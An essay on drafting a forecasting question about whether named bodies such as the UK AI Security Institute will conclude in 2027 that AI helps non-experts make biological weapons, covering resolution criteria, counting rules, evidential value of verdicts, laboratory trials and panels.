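Two careful forecasters who agree about what will happen in 2027 could still give this draft question probabilities of 60 per cent and 5 per cent. One might count a single cautious sentence from any agency as a yes, while the other might require a joint conclusion.

A seventh gap arises because, when a question names a source, Metaculus assumes by default that the writer cares about the true answer and not about the source's behaviour. Some forecasters might therefore take the draft to be about whether AI really helps attackers. A writer interested in the official verdict has to say so.

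It is best to settle all this before the question opens. Metaculus can clarify an open question, but a clarification that changes the meaning is unfair to people who have already forecast.

### Repairing the draft clause by clause

"Government experts" should become a list of named bodies. The revised question below names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the International AI Safety Report. It drops the word "government" because an independent panel wrote the report.

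A list of authorities can still name them incorrectly. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and any of five developments would resolve it Yes. One is an explicit statement by any of four bodies that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts. The British body is listed in the criteria as the "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute", although the background on the same page has its current name. The criteria also list the US AI Safety Institute, which has changed its name twice.

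A sensible moderator could work around the names. The fifth development, a new regulation or export control that cites the risk to non-experts as its justification, is a bigger problem. Governments often regulate as a precaution, so the market could resolve Yes without anyone having found uplift. The market's 70 per cent probability doesn't show how much comes from expected findings and how much from expected rules.

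The question also needs a counting rule. The revised version requires two of the three bodies to agree, so a single unusual judgment can't decide the answer, and the question can still be resolved if one body says nothing.

"Meaningful" is the vaguest word in the draft. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* uses a similar phrase but helpfully excludes models that only work like a slightly better search engine. The market relies on AI companies' own reports, or on independent ones if the companies' reports are "believed to be untrustworthy", but it doesn't specify who has to believe this.

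Resolution criteria also need a rule for hedged language. A commenter on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* expected a company to announce such an ability only in vague terms, such as "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production". The market's creator replied that this would be too vague for a Yes. This ruling on a likely case was useful, but it would have been more so in the criteria, where every trader would see it.

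The revised question therefore lists examples of wording that does and doesn't qualify. It drops "meaningful" and instead excludes any increase the body itself calls minor. It also requires a conclusion about biological weapons. Otherwise, a moderator would have to decide whether a result like UK AISI's, that AI helped novices write laboratory protocols, amounts to uplift for an attacker.

A minimum confidence level is harder to set, because AI evaluators rarely use the intelligence agencies' three levels. The revised question requires a body to present uplift as more likely than not. If the body states a confidence level, it must be at least moderate. The CIA's low-confidence judgment of January 2025 would have failed this test.

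A question that borrows an organization's definition is at risk because the organization may change it. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, OpenAI removed its "persuasion" category that April, so the question about it had no answer. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses the text as it stood on 19 December 2023, so later changes don't alter the question's meaning. But OpenAI may stop rating its models against that text. The revised question defines uplift itself instead of relying on NIST's definition, which is still a draft.

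People can disagree just as much about which type of publication counts. Manifold's question *will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents?* was to resolve Yes if "a similar report" to two studies from early 2024 found that AI made access far easier, but the criteria didn't define "similar". OpenAI then published test results for its o1 models, in which expert graders preferred o1-preview's answers to human experts' for accuracy 72 per cent of the time. A commenter argued that this might already be enough, but the earlier studies had compared people with and without AI, while this test compared a model's answers with experts' answers.

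A document with an organisation's logo on its cover does not always state the organisation's own view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), for example, appeared in a RAND series that presents "perspectives on timely policy issues". A moderator could reasonably treat its warning as RAND's finding or as two researchers' opinion. Under the revised question, only what a body issues in its own name counts.

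It does accept blog posts, since the British institute announces results that way. One such post, the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), mentions that the institute also shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The institute could therefore conclude that AI provides uplift and never publish it, which is a reason for forecasters to lower their probability of Yes.

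The writer must also choose whether to count a body's first position or its latest. If the first counts, the question can close as soon as a second body affirms uplift, and later pressure on either body can't change the answer. If the latest counts, opponents of a finding have until the deadline to get it withdrawn. The revised question still uses the latest position, because anyone who sees a Yes in January 2028 will assume the bodies hold that view. Only a published withdrawal or a new judgment can replace an earlier judgment, which makes quiet retractions harder.

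The question also needs a successor clause, in case a body changes its name or closes. Under this clause, the successor is whichever body takes over the work of testing models, so a new body with a similar name doesn't automatically qualify. For example, someone might mistake the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab for the AI Security Institute's successor. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of government funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200 million, largely in computing and model credits. The lab isn't the institute's successor, because it will initially work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, while the institute continues to test models. A question writer also might not want a judge that depends on the companies whose products it would judge.

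The clause on who speaks for a body matters because neither government institute is independent. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. A minister could plausibly claim to be correcting "the department's position". Under the revised question, ministers' statements don't count, whether they contradict a finding or exaggerate it.

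Finally, Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only as Yes or annulled. The revised question's fallback therefore counts both silence and unclear wording as not affirming uplift. This makes No more likely, but forecasters know that in advance and can allow for it.

### The revised question

> Will at least two of three named bodies conclude in 2027 that AI helps non-experts make or use biological weapons? This question resolves Yes if at least two of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the International AI Safety Report affirm uplift as of 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2027, regardless of whether they are right, and No otherwise. A body affirms uplift if it states that AI, with or without safeguards, gives people without specialist training in biology a greater ability to make or use a biological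 weapon than they would have with the internet and other tools but no AI. The body must present this as more likely than not, so "AI increases" and "AI probably increases" are enough, but "AI may increase" and "we cannot rule out" are not. Any probability it gives must be above 50 per cent, and any confidence level must be moderate or high. An increase that the body calls minor or negligible does not count, and a test result counts only if the body itself draws this conclusion from it. Only reports, papers and posts that a body issues in its own name on an official website during 2027 count, which excludes leaks, news reports, interviews and articles by individual staff. Ministers, parent departments and other agencies cannot change a body's position. A body's latest relevant judgment counts unless the body publishes a withdrawal; removing a page without explanation does not cancel a judgment.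 If a body changes its name, merges or closes, the organisation that takes over its relevant work replaces it, and if none does, the body's last judgment of 2027 stands. "AI" includes systems that a body calls "super intelligence". A body that publishes no relevant judgment in 2027, or only one too unclear to classify, does not affirm uplift. The question resolves as Ambiguous only if missing or inaccessible publications could change the answer.

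To test it on the six cases, suppose that in all but the first, the International AI Safety Report affirms uplift in 2027 and CAISSI publishes nothing relevant. The answer in those five cases then depends on the British institute.

| Case | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The British institute affirms uplift and CAISSI finds none | Yes | Two of the three bodies affirm it |
| The British institute "cannot rule out" uplift | No | The wording doesn't qualify |
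| A newspaper reports the institute's unpublished finding | No | It would count only if the institute published it by the deadline |
| The institute affirms uplift in March and publishes a withdrawal in October | No | The latest position counts |
| The government renames the institute, which then affirms uplift | Yes | The successor clause applies |
| The institute affirms uplift and a minister calls its report wrong | Yes | Only the institute can change its position |

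The revised question still requires some judgment. If a body wrote that AI "is lowering barriers to biological misuse", an administrator would have to decide whether that refers to people without specialist training. But the dispute would be about one sentence in one document, and the fallback would settle it if the sentence remained unclear.

### Whether long criteria drive people away

The revised question is more than twenty times as long as the draft. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agreed that many Manifold markets are far too vague, but warned that requiring every market to be as precise as Metaculus' questions would put people off. Having fewer questions on a neglected subject could be worse than having to annul a few.

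A long question can also mislead people who read only its title. The same commenter described a market about US government debt on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, where the detailed criteria differed from the headline and many traders lost money. The title of the revised question therefore includes the counting rule.

Metaculus recommends moving tedious details into fine print and, in its checklist, removing details that don't make a question more insightful. It also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is another reason to name three bodies rather than ten.

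Short questions don't necessarily attract forecasters either. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, a simply worded question about the company's cybersecurity rating, had eight forecasters when it resolved Yes. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), about the company's threshold for CBRN uplift, had one. By comparison, 354 people forecast whether a majority of intelligence organisations would support a laboratory origin for COVID-19. Public interest in the subject probably affects participation more than a few paragraphs of fine print do.

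### How much the counting rule changes the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three bodies independently has a 20 per cent chance of affirming uplift. The chance that none does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 48.8 per cent. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 0.8 per cent, so the chance of a majority is 10.4 per cent.

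| Rule | Bodies decide independently | Half and half | Bodies always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 48.8% | 34.4% | 20% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |

In the middle column, the bodies are equally likely to act as one or to decide independently, so each figure is the average of those on either side.

Links between the bodies make Yes less likely under the "any" rule and more likely under the other two, so a forecaster needs to know how much the bodies rely on one another. The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence that may include the institutes' results. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026 that draws on the AI Security Institute, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Adding that centre as a fourth body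 could count the institute's judgment twice.

An authority's silence also changes the odds. If CAISSI never publishes a judgment on biology, the other two must both affirm uplift to produce a majority of the three. If each authority that publishes has an independent 20 per cent chance of affirming uplift, CAISSI's silence lowers the probability of Yes from 10.4 to 4 per cent. Under the "any" rule, the drop is proportionally smaller, from 48.8 to 36 per cent.

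### Forecasting a verdict and forecasting a fact

A Yes means that the bodies affirmed uplift. Its strength as evidence that the uplift is real depends on how often they would affirm uplift if it were real and how often they would if it were not.

In another invented example, a forecaster thinks uplift is 60 per cent likely. She expects a single body to affirm it 30 per cent of the time if it is real and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. Out of 100 such situations, the body affirms uplift in 18 of the 60 where it is real and in 2 of the 40 where it isn't. The chance of Yes is therefore 20 per cent, even though the forecaster thinks uplift is probably real.

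If the answer is Yes, her belief that uplift is real should rise from 60 to 90 per cent, because uplift is real in 18 of those 20 cases. If the answer is No, her belief should fall only to 52.5 per cent, because uplift is still real in 42 of those 80 cases. A cautious body's silence is therefore weak evidence against uplift, and it is a serious mistake to read a No as proof that AI is harmless.

Now suppose that a government wants a finding of uplift, perhaps to justify a new law, and its pressure raises the 5 per cent to 30. The body then affirms uplift equally often whether or not it is real. The chance of a Yes rises to 30 per cent, but a Yes is no longer evidence about AI and leaves the forecaster's belief at 60 per cent. She can still forecast the verdict well by studying the politics.

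Pressure in the other direction also makes the body's verdict worthless as evidence. If a government that wants to protect its AI industry reduces the 30 per cent to 5, the body rarely affirms uplift in either case. Outsiders usually can't observe these rates. They still can't explain why the CIA changed its position on COVID-19, for example, so they don't know how much weight to give the change.

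The counting rule also affects the evidence. Suppose all three bodies have the original rates of 30 and 5 per cent and err independently.

| Rule | Chance of Yes | Belief in uplift after Yes | Belief in uplift after No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 45% | 87% | 38% |
| At least two | 13% | 98% | 54% |
| All three | 2% | Over 99% | 59% |

(The chance under the "any" rule is 45 per cent here and not 48.8, because all three bodies respond to the same underlying fact and so don't affirm uplift independently.)

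A strict rule makes a Yes very convincing but a No almost uninformative, while a No carries more weight under the "any" rule. A question writer who mainly wants reassurance that AI is not providing uplift might therefore prefer the "any" rule, while one who wants grounds for a costly policy would do better to require a majority.

The AI Digest survey is a real example of the difficulty. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its CBRN rating from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI concluded mainly that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help with biology. But OpenAI had strengthened ChatGPT agent's safeguards that year only as a precaution, so the forecasters may have judged the technology correctly and underestimated the company's caution. Epoch AI also thinks some of them expected OpenAI to play down the risk, which is a judgment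 about the company's incentives rather than biology.

### Using a measured result instead

A writer can avoid having to interpret official verdicts by asking about the result of an experiment. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) publicly specified their main outcome in advance: whether a novice completed three core laboratory tasks. Assessors judged each task without knowing which participants had used AI. The question "Will the group with AI do significantly better on this outcome?" would have resolved No.

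In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists overestimated the most, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent.

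Even here the criteria have to be exact. In the trial's cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. A question about whether AI "significantly improved cell culture" could therefore resolve either way, depending on whether people who dropped out count as failures.

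Later work can also change what a result means. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original study had recorded 56 participants as requesting the correct DNA fragments, but many had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain part of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

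The reanalysis didn't change the main result, so the answer to a question tied to that outcome would have stayed the same. But the answer applies only to the models of mid-2025. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, a researcher who worked on the trial counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher personally proposes running such trials about twice a year. Until trials are that regular, a question about the next one needs a rule for how to settle it if nobody runs one.

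A trial also covers only one kind of attacker. The same researcher notes that testing whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder, and that trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice. For instance, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models find mistakes. A measured result is the better choice for a writer who wants a clear answer about novices in a laboratory, but it can't replace a judgment about real attackers.

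### Appointing a panel

Before forecasting begins, a question writer can appoint a panel to make that broader judgment. If the outcome of the Manifold market on pandemic agents proved ambiguous, its creator would consult two named people and go with the majority view of the three. The creator also disclosed that he worked for SecureBio, where colleagues evaluate the biological risks of AI models.

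The alternative is to find a judge after the argument has started, when each side has a reason to prefer one who is likely to agree with it. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about when restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter.

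Critics can fairly object that a panel only moves discretion from the administrator to the panellists. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a similar choice, in which a writer can settle the details in advance or state general principles and have a procedure for deciding the details later. Someone has to exercise judgment either way. Naming the panel in advance lets forecasters study the views of the people who will decide. But they may end up forecasting three people's opinions, and one panellist decides the answer whenever the other two disagree.

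Platforms also limit what a question writer can delegate. Metaculus makes the final decision on every question itself, apart from its occasional Resolution Councils, and under its writing guidelines, question writers should not give that power to community members. Manifold is more flexible. Its *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving a partly true outcome to a percentage, such as 75 per cent Yes, so that traders still get a payout that reflects what happened. A panel split two to one could likewise be reported as 67 per cent, though that figure would measure the panel's disagreement, not the probability of uplift.

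A panel would add little to the revised question. The remaining disputes are about the wording of a document, and the rule that unclear wording doesn't count takes less effort to apply. A panel is more useful for a question about whether uplift is real, since no single trial or official report can settle that.

### Asking about the fact and the verdict together

A writer who cares about both uplift and what official bodies say about it can ask two questions. The first could be about the main outcome of the next large laboratory trial or a panel's judgment of the evidence, and the second would be the revised question about official bodies. A high probability on the first and a low one on the second would show readers that forecasters expected uplift but also official caution, which a single forecast can't show.

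A Metaculus conditional pair links two such questions: forecasters estimate the chance of one event if another happens and the chance if it doesn't. They could estimate how likely two bodies are to affirm uplift if a trial finds a significant effect, and how likely if it finds none. These estimates are close to the 30 and 5 per cent in the earlier example. If forecasters gave nearly the same answer to both, they would be predicting that the verdict will depend little on the evidence. The trial would have to report well before the verdict deadline to give the bodies time to respond.

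Researchers have used the same approach to connect test results with actual harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeed with AI and 5 per cent without it. Given that result, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so forecasters thought that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an actual outbreak.

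Conditional forecasts can be only partly checked. Once the trial's result is known, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the result that didn't occur without scoring it, so nobody can check whether forecasters were right about how officials would have reacted to that result.
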